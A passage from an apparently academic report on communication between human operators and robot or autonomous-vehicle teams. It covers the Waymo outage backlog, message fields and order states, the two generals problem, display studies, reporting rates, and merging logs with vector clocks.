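Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times that night, and at least one emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and remote help for the cars, which were nominally separate channels.

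Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes another channel, in which the mayor stood in the emergency management department and texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of cars that were in the way. The first reported text, at 5:46 p.m., was about a car blocking a fire truck, and the texts continued for another three hours. This improvisation was useful, but it depended on one official having the chief executive's phone number.

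### Lost connection or too few people

A car that has lost its connection looks the same from the street as a car whose request nobody has answered, because both are stopped and waiting. The two problems have different causes and different remedies.

| | Lost connection | Too few people to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the request | It never arrives, or the answer never gets back | It arrives and waits in a queue |
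| What the remote center sees | Old data from the car, or none | Current data and a long list of requests |
| What would help | A second network, or a safe action the car can take alone | More staff, fewer requests, or urgent requests first |
| What would not help | More staff | A better radio |

The evidence from San Francisco points mainly to too few people. Waymo blamed the backlog. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The power cut also knocked out cellular networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), so some cars may have lost contact as well. Waymo did not discuss this in its account of the evening, so the share of stalls caused by lost connections is unknown.

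Queues can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive a minute and cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks now will wait half an hour. Even if requests then drop back to five a minute, the team needs another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

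These numbers are invented because the real ones are not public. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car or how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January the company had also refused to give a state commission the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets.

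Staffing for the average day fails here because the problems are not independent, which is also why quick retries fail behind a concrete pillar. One power cut makes every car in the area hesitate at once. A small rescue team can have the same problem. If smoke makes six robots stop and request help together, and their only operator needs 30 seconds for each, the last robot waits two and a half minutes before the operator looks at its request.

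The order in which remote workers answer the cars' requests also matters. Pictures from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law center, points out that some cars may have to move before others can. If a remote worker clears the third car in a line while the first is still waiting, the third car still can't move. This dependency is hard to see when each car is treated as a separate request.

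Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The first change is probably the most effective, since cars that hesitate less send fewer requests, which keeps a queue from forming. But it also means there may no longer be a person able to stop a car that misjudges a junction.

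In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, who supervised Southern's thesis, argues that the episode shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

Regulators have started to act, but more on driverless cars blocking emergency crews than on remote staffing. Texas introduced rules that require licenses and emergency response plans for autonomous fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July 2026, the US road safety regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that their makers fix the problem (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

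Later incidents are hard to classify. After a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas, a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes the body camera video but does not establish whether anyone had tried the hotline. The car may have lost its connection, been waiting for an answer or failed to detect that it was in the way. To determine which, an investigator would need to know when the car sent a request for help, when the request reached a person and when the answer reached the car.

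## Designing messages and status displays that people can check

The times an investigator would need in the Dallas case are just as useful to an operator during a mission, and a short message can include them.

### What a report should contain

Take the boat that finished searching the north bank during an outage and then turned south after something it had detected. Suppose its report reads, "Found something, going after it." That is true, but the operator can't tell which boat sent it, how old the news is or whether anyone has to reply. A more useful report has these fields:

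| Field | Content | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and report number | Boat 1, report 27 | The operator takes a repeat for a second discovery |
| Addressee | Alpha to act, Bravo to note | Each operator leaves the reply to the other |
| Event time | 12:02 | After an outage, old news looks new |
| State or order | North bank finished, following a floating object south | Someone sends another boat to the north bank |
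| Reason | The object may be a person | The operator takes the new course for a fault |
| Expiry | Out of date after 12:07 | Someone relies on a position that is long out of date |
| Reply needed | "Continue" or "return" by 12:06, otherwise the boat waits at the road bridge | The boat waits for an answer that nobody knows it needs |

This takes about 230 characters to write out. Even an underwater acoustic link running at 1 kilobit per second could carry it in about 2 seconds.

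The full message is too long to say aloud, since long spoken instructions led to more errors in air traffic control. A spoken version might be "Boat One to Alpha, possible person in the water, following it south. Continue or return?", with the rest shown on a screen.

Nine of the 16 people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed wanted to be able to ask robots for explanations. It may work better for robots to send a short reason without being asked. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated search and rescue task in which a researcher played a remote robot. Training people to ask for explanations increased communication but did not improve performance. A moderate amount of explanation worked best, with the robot sending information unprompted.

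The last field also gives a fallback, so the operator knows what the boat will do if the reply gets lost. Some of Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees wanted a robot that asks for help and then does something else until somebody answers.

### The states of an order

An order from the operator to the boat passes through six states:

| State | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
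| Sent | The operator's computer has transmitted the order | The link loses it |
| Delivered | The vehicle has received it intact | The vehicle's software misinterprets it |
| Understood | The vehicle has returned its interpretation, which matches what the operator meant | The vehicle has too little battery |
| Accepted | The vehicle has checked that it can carry out the order and added it to its plan | Another task comes first |
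| Started | The vehicle is working on it | The vehicle gets stuck, or its work has no effect |
| Done | The vehicle has achieved the result, ideally confirmed by a sensor | The situation changes again |

A single tick mark could stand for any stage from "delivered" to "done". Its designer may have meant "delivered", while an operator in a hurry takes it to mean that the vehicle is doing the job. If each of the four steps from "delivered" to "done" succeeds 95% of the time, vehicles complete only 81% of the orders with a tick, and the operator can't tell which 19% were not completed.

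Refused and expired orders need their own marks. Otherwise an order the vehicle has discarded looks the same as one still waiting.

Franck and colleagues describe a tagged robot boat that obeys an order to defend its flag but can't tag anybody. Even six states would not have exposed this failure, because the order would have reached "started" as usual and an order to defend has no natural "done". For open-ended orders like this, the display should also show whether the work is having any effect, for example "defending, last 3 tag requests refused".

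During an outage, the display can accurately show only the last state the vehicle reported and when, as in "Accepted at 12:03, nothing since". Showing "in progress" would be a guess about what the vehicle is doing now.

Showing the state of every order adds clutter, since ten vehicles with three orders each have 30 states. The software could hide most of them and highlight only stalled orders, such as one that a vehicle received ten seconds ago but hasn't accepted.

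### The two generals problem

If the channel can lose any message, no finite number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain that they agree. This is known as the two generals problem, and a designer can't solve it by adding more acknowledgements, such as having the operator's computer confirm the vehicle's confirmation of an order.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger. General A sends "attack at dawn". If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows and may stay in camp, so B can't safely attack yet. B sends an acknowledgement. If it arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. If A acknowledges it in turn, A doesn't know whether that message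 arrived.

According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalized the coordinated attack problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Following a few rounds of messages doesn't rule out some cleverer scheme, but a general argument does:

1. Suppose a scheme exists that sometimes leads both generals to attack and never leads one to attack alone.
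2. Of all the ways it can lead to an attack, take the one in which the fewest messages get through. Look at the last message to arrive, and say that A sent it.
3. Now suppose the enemy catches that messenger and every later one. Nothing changes from A's point of view, so A still attacks.
4. B must attack too, because the scheme never leaves a general to attack alone.
5. Both generals have now attacked with one message fewer than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

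The only exception would be an attack that needs no messages, but the generals are assumed to stay in camp unless they communicate.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explain that the generals need common knowledge of the attack to attack safely. Each must know about it, know that the other knows, and so on without end. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that however many messages arrive, the generals never gain common knowledge that even one was delivered. Any scheme that guarantees neither general will attack alone therefore ensures that neither ever attacks, a result that *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem.

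People routinely coordinate successfully because they accept less than certainty. In Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, a pair stop checking once they believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. The theorem rules out certainty, but repeating a message can make agreement very likely, as long as messages are lost at random.

More commonly, the sender doesn't know how to interpret silence. Suppose an operator sends an order once over a link that loses 30% of messages at random. An acknowledgement comes back 49% of the time. The other 51% of the time the operator hears nothing, but in about two-fifths of those cases the vehicle has received the order and only its acknowledgement was lost. An operator who assumes that the vehicle hasn't acted because it hasn't replied will often be wrong.

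The practical solution is to choose actions that are safe even if the last reply gets lost. Suppose a robot switches off the power to a flooded room so that a rescuer can enter. The rescuer goes in only after receiving "power off", and the robot keeps the power off until it receives "I'm out". If the first message gets lost, the rescuer waits outside a safe room, and if the second gets lost, the room stays without power longer than necessary. Neither loss puts anyone at risk of electrocution, and the robot never needs to know whether its message arrived. A timer that restored the power after ten minutes would make this arrangement unsafe, because the robot could turn the power on without confirmation that the rescuer had left.

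Orders should also be safe to repeat, because a sender who gets no reply will usually try again. Dahlin warns in lecture notes on computer systems that after a crash, an operation on a remote machine may have happened "zero, once, or ten times". An order to climb to 50 m is safe to repeat, whereas a drone that carries out "climb 10 m" ten times rises 100 m. Sequence numbers let a vehicle discard duplicates, but Dahlin points out that a crash can make a sender reuse old numbers, so it is better if duplicates do no harm.

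### Speech, text, icons and map overlays

The best form for a message depends on whether the operator is looking at the display when it arrives and whether they will need it again later.

| Form | Does it persist? | Does it interrupt? | Does it need the eyes? | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | No, unless software records it | Yes | No | Short, urgent reports |
| Text | Yes, until it scrolls away | Only with a sound or a flash | Yes, for a few seconds | Reasons, numbers and orders |
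| Icon | Yes, but each change erases the previous state | Only if it blinks or comes with a sound | Yes, for a glance | Current state |
| Map overlay | Yes, until the next update | Rarely | Yes, and on the right part of the map | Places, routes and search areas |

Any message that stays on display can become out of date, so text, icons and overlays all need to show how old their information is. Speech avoids this problem only because it is gone in a few seconds.

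Sounds can direct people to a display they aren't watching. Eleven of the 16 people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed discussed audio alerts. In one system, a sound plays when a robot regains contact, so the operator can look at what it collected while away. Interviewees warned that such alerts fail in noisy places, where vibration might work better. They also warned that people can't tell many different sounds apart and start to ignore them. Two suggested replacing beeps with short phrases such as "low battery going home", which gives the problem and the robot's response.

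After kayakers in Project Aquaticus had trouble following the game by sound alone, Novitzky and colleagues designed a cockpit display with lighted icons for four states: the player is tagged, has the flag, is in a flag zone or is close enough to tag an opponent. The team sent draft icons to 40 people, and 17 replied. For each state, the team chose the icon that respondents identified most accurately, then built a prototype from LED strips and clear acrylic.

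Seventeen survey replies are probably enough to identify a confusing icon, but they can't show whether a kayaker will notice an icon while steering. The display also shows only the player's own state, so a kayaker could see why the game had rejected their tag but not that their robot had been tagged.

Franck and colleagues proposed an augmented-reality overlay to fill that gap. It would show the robot's role and tag status, the flag's location and the available commands in the operator's view of the river, so that operators wouldn't have to remember the commands' wording. An arrow would point to the robot and change color with distance. They worried about showing too much at once, so they planned each feature as a layer that someone could switch off.

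They also planned to show "tagged" in red and "not tagged" in green. That would be a poor choice if color were the only difference, since some people can't easily tell red from green. In a game between a red team and a blue team, people might also mistake a red status symbol for a team marker.

Neither paper reports a test of whether its display helps players, though both displays are sensible responses to a real complaint. Novitzky and colleagues planned to put one player at a time through a confusing series of events, with or without the icons, and ask about the state of the game. Franck and colleagues planned tests in virtual reality, but their results section gives only the results they expected. Their 2020 paper, which Novitzky co-wrote, still describes players as getting status over the radio.

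### Comparing display designs

Patel and colleagues did compare displays, with 28 students working in pairs. Each pair had eight minutes to direct nine simulated robots that pushed six objects to a goal. Half the students tried four ways of presenting information:

- no information from the robots or the other operator
- labels on the robots, which showed each robot's heading and current task, and the partner's commands
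- side panels, which listed every robot and object, flagged faults with a blinking exclamation mark and included a log
- both labels and panels.

The other half compared talking, sharing a display, doing both and doing neither. Patel and colleagues ranked the options on each questionnaire item that showed a difference and added up the points. They did the same with the students' own preference rankings.

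| What the operators had | Score from questionnaires | Score from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **First group** | | |
| No information | 22 | 16 |
| Side panels and log | 38 | 29 |
| Labels on robots | 63.5 | 40 |
| Labels and panels | 76.5 | 55 |
| **Second group** | | |
| Neither talk nor shared display | 24 | 16 |
| Shared display | 53 | 30 |
| Talk | 67 | 38 |
| Talk and shared display | 96 | 56 |

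The combinations ranked best in both groups. Thirteen of the 14 students in the first group picked the labels on the robots as the most useful feature. They ranked the panels alone below no information at all for understanding what their partner was doing. In the second group, talk was better than the shared display for following the partner, but worse for understanding and predicting the robots.

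Task scores did not differ significantly in either group, perhaps because practice hid any difference. One of the two results may also contain a mistake, since the paper reports identical test statistics for both groups.

Every student had a fast, stable connection, so the rankings could change in an outage. The labels appear only on robots in view, while the panels cover every robot, so a panel is more likely to show that a robot has lost contact while the operator is looking elsewhere. Labels and panels use the same data, so a failed link makes both out of date. Talking can serve as a backup for a shared display only if the voice channel uses a different network.

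People also don't always perform best with the display they prefer. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, had 29 US soldiers answer a simulated robot's requests for help, including questions about which building it should watch. One design put colored boxes around the buildings, while another also grayed out the rest of the scene. Soldiers rated the grayed-out design slightly more usable but chose the right building 45% of the time, compared with 57% for the plain boxes. Barber and colleagues suggest that the surrounding detail helped soldiers identify the buildings.

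The robot also asked which route to take. Soldiers answered 72% of requests correctly when long arrows showed where each route led and what was in the way, compared with 55% when short arrows showed only the direction. The long arrows were more mentally demanding, so a display that feels easy may leave out something the operator needs. However, the simulation paused during each request, and a soldier under time pressure might do worse with the more detailed design.

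Some displays show how the robots are working together instead of what each one is doing. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach had novice operators drive the lead robot of three while the other two followed in a triangle. It is hard to tell from three separate camera pictures whether a follower is falling behind. The paper's "relation tool" shows each robot as a dot, with the followers placed by their distance and angle from the leader, so a broken formation appears as a distorted shape.

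Nine people tried the formation task, and the analysis covers eight of them. On the open course, they had the fewest failures when they used the relation tool with all three cameras. On the course with an obstacle, they had the fewest when they used the tool with only the leader's camera, perhaps because the extra pictures were distracting during a difficult maneuver. In a separate task, seven people had to keep two robots pushing a bar at equal speed, and they did better with the tool than with cameras alone.

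The reversal between courses may not replicate because there were so few operators, but it is a reason to let people hide parts of a display. The experiments also assumed that data from the robots kept arriving. If a follower's telemetry stopped, its dot might stay where it should be while the robot was stuck far behind. A coordination display therefore needs to show the age of its data at least as much as a map does.

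In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) added a chat window to the map and status table that operators use to follow underwater vehicles. An operator can type a question, such as how much of a survey a vehicle has finished, and the software answers from a database of mission events. It also posts timestamped updates, keeps critical alerts in view and sets reminders on request.

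Robb and colleagues showed a recorded mission at eight times normal speed to sixteen people who had worked on the original display, pausing it to ask eight questions about the vehicle and its mission. On average, participants answered 85% correctly. They used the chat for an average of 6.3 answers and the map and table for 3.9, counting answers that used both in each total. People who relied more on the chat tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for differences in how people prefer to think about space.

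This is weaker evidence that chat supports situation awareness than Robb and colleagues take it to be, because nobody did the task without the chat. Perhaps the more attentive people used it more. The chat software could also directly answer some of the questions, such as the one about the mission's total progress.

The software responded appropriately to 86% of the queries it should have been able to handle, or 79% when misspelled and out-of-scope queries are included. One participant complained that it reported a "general electric fault" but couldn't explain what that was.

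The database held a complete record of the simulated mission. At sea, where acoustic links are slow and unreliable, the software would have only the data that had reached it. An answer such as "The vehicle has completed 20% of the survey" could then be badly out of date, so it should include the time of the vehicle's last report.

### How often to report

Operators want to stay informed, but every update takes some of their attention, and spoken updates add up quickly. If a robot gives a three-second spoken report every 12 seconds, it takes up a quarter of the operator's listening time, and four such robots would take up all of it.

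In one part of a study by Barber and colleagues, soldiers watched a simulated street for threats while a robot patrolled elsewhere. They could request the robot's latest report at any time, as text or as a picture. New information was available every 10 seconds, and the soldiers made a request every 12.4 seconds on average.

That figure would make a poor standard for real missions, because the soldiers knew they would have to answer questions about the robot's safety and a request took only one click. The number of requests also varied widely between soldiers. Each stretch of the route offered about 14 new reports, but the spread implies that some soldiers made considerably more requests than that, so they must have called up some reports more than once, perhaps to see them in both formats. Each report had a number, so a soldier could tell a new one from a repeat. The numbering restarted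 at every corner, which was harmless here, but after an outage an operator might not know which "report 5" they were looking at.

Soldiers requested fewer reports when they were busiest:

| People appearing on the soldier's street | Reports requested per stretch of route |
|---|---|
| 15 a minute | 11.7 |
| 30 a minute | 12.9 |
| 60 a minute | 9.2 |

Barber and colleagues conclude that robots should adapt their reports to the soldier's task instead of sending them at fixed intervals. But the busy soldiers may have wanted just as much information and had no time to ask for it. In Senaratne and colleagues' interviews, 14 of the 16 people said they need more awareness when a task is more critical or difficult. A robot that sends less whenever its operator is busy could therefore withhold information when the operator most needs it. It makes more sense to hold back routine reports at such times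 and still report danger at once.

The choice between text and pictures seems to be mostly a matter of taste. Seventeen soldiers preferred text and 12 preferred pictures, a difference that could easily be chance. Soldiers could read the number of threats directly in the text but had to count them in the pictures. But each picture looked different from the last, which may have made a new report easier to spot. Most soldiers settled on one format early, but 25 of the 29 used both at some point, so it is worth keeping both available.

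Some of Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees said that the right amount of information also depends on the number of robots and the stage of the mission. Eight said they need more awareness when one person supervises more robots, though some added that this should be a broad overview rather than details of every robot. Five said the need is greatest at the start of a mission, before they know what to expect. An operator returning after an outage may be similarly unsure what to expect, and a change table linking each important change to an object on the map would probably help more than a burst of routine updates.

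For now, operators do much of this work themselves. Ten interviewees regularly scanned their displays or the robots to keep up with the whole mission, and some kept track in their heads of how long they had neglected each robot. Nine suggested that software could track their attention and remind them to look around. But too many reminders would become a nuisance. Two of the 16 people who tried Robb and colleagues' chat thought it sometimes gave too much information, although one of them blamed the frequent updates on the sped-up mission.

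Regular updates don't have to overload people if software handles most of them. Each vehicle can send a heartbeat and its position every second, and the software can use them to update the map and the age of each item. It needs to interrupt the operator only when something important changes, a vehicle needs an answer, an order stalls or an expected report fails to arrive. The operator can then assume that nothing needs attention when there are no alerts.

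That inference fails if the monitoring software itself freezes. With a counter beside each vehicle showing the seconds since its last heartbeat, the operator could detect a freeze because the counters would stop.

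## Keeping a communication log that can be put back in order

A status display shows only the current state, because each update replaces the one before it. To work out afterward what happened during an outage, a team needs a communication log, a lasting record of its messages and events with their times and sources. While the link is down, each vehicle and each person sees only part of what happens, so each has to keep a separate log in a form that can be combined with the others later.

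### What to record during an outage

Suppose an operator is working with two robot boats, A and B, and loses contact with B. B's log should have these fields:

| Field | Example | What it settles later |
|---|---|---|
| Source and record number | Boat B, third start, record 41 | Whether two records are copies of one |
| Event time | 10:02:27 by B's clock | When the event happened, if the clock was right |
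| Receipt time | 10:05:02, for a message from A | When B learned of something A did |
| Order state | "Search the side channel", started | What B was trying to do |
| Counts | [0, 0, 1] | Which earlier events could have influenced this one |
| Gaps | Nothing from the operator since 10:02:01 | Whether silence means that nothing happened |

"Third start" means B's software has started three times. Including it keeps records distinct if a crash resets the numbering. The worked example below shows how to use the counts to put events in order.

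A message has one event time but a different receipt time in each log, so anyone merging the logs must keep all of these times. If boat A heard about a casualty at 10:05 and the operator heard at 10:20, a merged log with only the 10:05 time would make it look as if the operator had known for 15 minutes and done nothing.

Team members have to mark gaps as they occur, because nobody can tell later whether an empty stretch of log means a quiet period, a sensor that was off or a full disk. A short entry every minute, even one that only confirms the logger is running, limits this uncertainty to a minute.

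The operator's computer should log every order, including those that drew no acknowledgement, as well as what it displayed and when the operator opened it. People away from a computer need another way to keep a log. Scientists aboard Alvin, a research submarine that carries people, each get a handheld recorder for spoken notes, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Data Deliverables Summary for HOV Alvin*. Staff copy the audio after each dive and also supply a table of events, each linked to sensor readings and a picture. Someone still has to match the audio to the table, which is easier if each speaker starts by reading out the time.

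### Storing records and passing them on

With store-and-forward, a vehicle keeps its records until it can pass them on. *RFC 9171* (Burleigh, Fall and Birrane) specifies a general method for this, the Bundle Protocol, for networks in which the sender and receiver may never be connected at the same time.

For boat B's log, the process could go like this:

1. B writes each record to its own storage before trying to send it.
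2. When B meets A, they compare lists of the records they hold.
3. A requests the records it lacks, stores them and acknowledges each one.
4. A later passes them to the operator's computer with B's original numbers, times and counts unchanged.
5. B deletes its copy only after hearing that the operator's computer has the record, since A might sink on the way.

The team's own software has to make the final check that a message arrived, because the Bundle Protocol does not ensure delivery. Saboia and colleagues wrote such software for their underground robots. It kept each important message in a queue until an acknowledgement came back. Passing records through a teammate also saves time. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that robots in the Subterranean Challenge several times sent their finds home through another robot and then carried on deeper.

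The comparison in step 2 can require very little data. In *Enabling Large-scale Heterogeneous Collaboration with Opportunistic Communications* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2023), robots first exchange 6-byte headers that identify the robot, the type of message and the time. Each robot then requests the newer messages in order of priority. In 116 minutes of field tests, seven of 1,720 exchanges broke off before the end, though the robots began an exchange only when the signal was strong. The robots' clocks do not have to agree, because the software compares a message's time only with earlier times from the same robot.

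However, this system passes on only the latest message of each type. That works for maps, since a new map replaces the old one, but it would leave gaps in a log. If B accepts an order, starts on it and then gives up, all before meeting A, A receives only "gave up". A log needs a separate number for every event, and the software has to forward every event.

Numbers also make duplicates easy to remove. If B's record 41 reaches the operator directly and again through A, the computer keeps one copy. It should match records by number rather than by contents, because two identical "blocked" reports may describe different incidents. If two records have the same number but different contents, it should keep both and warn someone, since the cause could be a crash or tampering.

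The Bundle Protocol identifies a message by its source, creation time and a sequence number. Burleigh and colleagues recommend that a device without an accurate clock set the creation time to zero and never reset its sequence counter. Each message also has a lifetime, after which the network should delete it. An order to enter a room should be deleted when it expires, but the log should still record that the operator sent it and that it expired.

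Storage is rarely the limit. *MOSAIC* (2026) puts the traffic of a whole robot team, after its developers had trimmed it, at about 20 Mbps. An hour of that is 9 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card but would take more than five days to send over the 0.15 Mbps HaLow link described earlier. Over the same link, boat B could send an hour's records in these times:

| What B has stored | Assumed size | Time to send |
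|---|---|---|
| List of record numbers for 600 events | 3.6 kilobytes | 0.2 seconds |
| The 600 event records | 120 kilobytes | 6 seconds |
| Its position at every second | 72 kilobytes | 4 seconds |
| Ten minutes of compressed speech | 1.2 megabytes | 1 minute |
| An hour of compressed video | 450 megabytes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

B still sends its current position and order first, as it does whenever a team reconnects. The list of record numbers should come next, so that if the link drops again after a second, the operator knows which records exist and can ask for them. After that, B should send records about danger, finds and orders, then the remaining events and its track. Speech and video can wait until somebody requests a particular minute.

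Records arrive out of order, but this is harmless if each one contains enough information to put it back in its place.

### Why sorting by clock fails

The obvious way to merge logs is to sort all records by event time. Suppose A is guarding a post on the river and B is near a side channel. The operator's clock and A's clock are right, but B's is 7 seconds fast.

| True time | Event | Time in the log | Counts: operator, A, B |
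|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | Operator sends B "hold", and the link loses it | 10:02:05 | [1, 0, 0] |
| 10:02:20 | B enters the side channel | 10:02:27 | [0, 0, 1] |
| 10:03:10 | B tells A that it is blocked | 10:03:17 | [0, 0, 2] |
| 10:03:12 | A receives B's message | 10:03:12 | [0, 1, 2] |
| 10:03:15 | A reports that it is leaving its post | 10:03:15 | [0, 2, 2] |
| 10:03:16 | Operator receives A's report | 10:03:16 | [2, 2, 2] |

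Sorting the log by its recorded times puts A's receipt of the message five seconds before B sent it. A also appears to leave its post before B asks for help, so an investigator might conclude that A left for no reason.

Sorting the records by when they reached the operator would be no better, because B's record of entering the channel might arrive an hour later and end up last.

A small clock error can be harmless. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) shows that a message is never timestamped as received before it was sent if the clocks disagree by less than the shortest time a message takes, minus a tiny allowance for drift. In the example, the clocks disagree by 7 seconds, which is too much for a message that takes 2. A small radio message may take only a few milliseconds, so the clocks would have to agree more closely than that.

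Satellite navigation provides time that accurate, but robots often lose the signal in the same tunnels, buildings and water where they lose radio contact. Drift during a mission is a smaller problem. Lamport gives the error of a typical crystal clock as at most one part in a million. At that rate, a clock would take 81 days to drift by 7 seconds. Cheaper clocks drift faster, but if a boat's clock is several seconds out, someone probably set it wrong.

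### Ordering events without clocks

Lamport's alternative is a relation called "happened before", which depends only on who did what and who sent messages to whom. It has three rules:

- If one member does X and later does Y, X happened before Y.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If X happened before Y, and Y happened before Z, then X happened before Z.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. This means that no chain of messages ran from either one to the other, so neither could have influenced the other. Concurrent events may occur at different times.

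Vector clocks let software work out this relation from the records alone. Every member keeps a list of counts, one for each member of the team, all starting at zero. The rules are short:

1. At each event, add one to your own count and save the whole list with the record.
2. Send the list with every message.
3. On receipt of a message, first take the larger of each pair of counts, yours and the sender's. Then add one to your own, because the receipt is also an event.

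Event X happened before event Y if none of X's counts is larger than the matching count in Y and at least one is smaller. If each event has at least one count larger than the other's matching count, the events are concurrent.

In the example, B enters the channel and records [0, 0, 1], then sends its message with [0, 0, 2]. A has done nothing yet, so its list is [0, 0, 0]. When A receives the message, it takes the larger of each count, which gives [0, 0, 2], and adds one to its own count to get [0, 1, 2]. Sending its report raises this to [0, 2, 2]. The operator already has [1, 0, 0] from sending "hold". When the report arrives, the operator takes the larger counts, which gives [1, 2, 2], and adds one for the receipt to get [2, 2, 2].

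B's sending is marked [0, 0, 2] and A's receipt [0, 1, 2]. No count in the first list is larger, and A's count is smaller, so B's sending came first. Comparing the other events in the same way gives the right order despite the 7-second error: B entered the channel and sent its message, A received it and reported leaving, and the operator received the report.

The counts also keep readers of the log from unfairly concluding that B ignored the operator's "hold". That message has the counts [1, 0, 0], and B's entry into the channel has [0, 0, 1]. Each has a larger count than the other in one position, so the two events are unordered, even though the clocks put "hold" at 10:02:05 and B's entry 22 seconds later, at 10:02:27.

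Mattern's *Logical Time* explains that if an event has the count 2 for some member, it may depend on that member's first two events but not on any later ones. B's count for the operator is 0 when B enters the channel and still 0 when B reports being blocked 50 seconds later. Nothing from the operator had reached B by then, at least through any channel that carries counts, so the log gives no grounds for saying that B disobeyed.

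### Some practical points about vector clocks

Lamport's version saves space by having each member keep a single number. The member raises it at every event and, on receiving a message, moves it past the sender's number. "Hold" would then be 1 and B's message to A would be 2. Sorting by these numbers never puts a receipt before its sending, but it makes "hold" appear to precede B's message, when the two are unrelated. Mattern points out that a single number can't be used to show that one event was unable to affect another, which somebody defending B needs to show.

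*Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering* (Fidge, 1988) presents a version of vector clocks for programs whose parts may each keep a separate trace of events. Fidge suggests imagining the events as beads on wires, with one wire for each member. The beads can slide as long as they stay in order on their own wire and every message still points forward in time. In the example, the "hold" bead can slide past everything B did, because no message ties it to B's wire, but it can't slide past the operator's receipt of A's report, which is on the same wire.

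Unlike the rule above, Fidge's rule for receiving a message also adds one to the count for the sender, and Fidge's test for order requires a strictly larger count. Under that test, the sending and receipt in the example would wrongly appear unordered, because B's count is 2 in both. Either set of rules works, but a team that buys robots from two manufacturers has to make sure that all of them use the same set.

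The lists are short in a small team. With 12 members and 4 bytes for each count, a list is 48 bytes long, which an underwater link at 1 kilobit per second could send in about 0.4 seconds. Mattern mentions that a sender can shorten the list by including only the counts that have changed since its last message to the same receiver. Over an unreliable link, this is safe only if the sender compares the counts with those in the last message the receiver acknowledged. Otherwise, the receiver could miss changes that were in a lost message.

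The operator's computer can also use the counts to detect missing records. When A's report arrives with [0, 2, 2], the counts show that B has done at least two things, even though the computer has no record from B. The computer can add two blank entries to the merged log, marked "B1, not yet received" and "B2, not yet received", and request the missing records when B is back in range. The counts don't show whether B has done anything since.

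Clocks are still useful because counts don't show how long anything took. The messages also help to correct the clocks. B stamped its message 10:03:17 and A received it at 10:03:12, so B's clock must be at least 5 seconds ahead of A's. If A replies at 10:04:00 and B receives the reply at 10:04:08 by its own clock, B's clock can be at most 8 seconds ahead. If the difference between the clocks was constant, B entered the channel between 10:02:19 and 10:02:22 by A's clock, well after "hold" was sent. The clock times can show that the operator sent the order in time, and the counts show that B had not received it.

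Burleigh and colleagues describe another method for devices that have no accurate clock. Each device records in the message how long the message waited there. If a report waited 40 seconds on B and 20 seconds on A, it is a minute old when it reaches the operator, whatever B's clock showed.

### What happened, and who knew

An investigator needs to know what happened and also what each member knew when it acted. At 10:03:15, as A left its post, the situation was this:

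| Member | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Hold" had gone out to B | The link had lost it, B was blocked and A was leaving |
| A | B was blocked | The operator wanted B to hold |
| B | It was blocked | The operator had sent "hold", and whether A had received its message |

Each of them acted sensibly on the information it had, but B ended up stuck and nobody was guarding the post. A log that only listed events in the right order would make the operator look careless for not recalling A and B, even though the operator first heard of trouble a second after A reported leaving.

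The counts set an upper limit on what a member knew. The operator's [2, 2, 2] includes both of B's events, but A's report may have said only "leaving my post", with no mention of B. The operator may also not have read the report yet, which can be checked against the logged time when it was opened.

Mattern describes an extension, the matrix clock, in which each member also keeps the latest copy it has received of every other member's counts. B could then tell whether A had received its message. A robot with a full disk could also use it to delete only the records that everyone else already has.

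One event can affect another through a channel that carries no counts. In Lamport's example, someone enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. The remedy is to record the call in the system. For instance, the caller can read out the number of the first request, and the friend can enter it with the second. A robot team can similarly give people a quick way to log a shout, a wave or a phone call.

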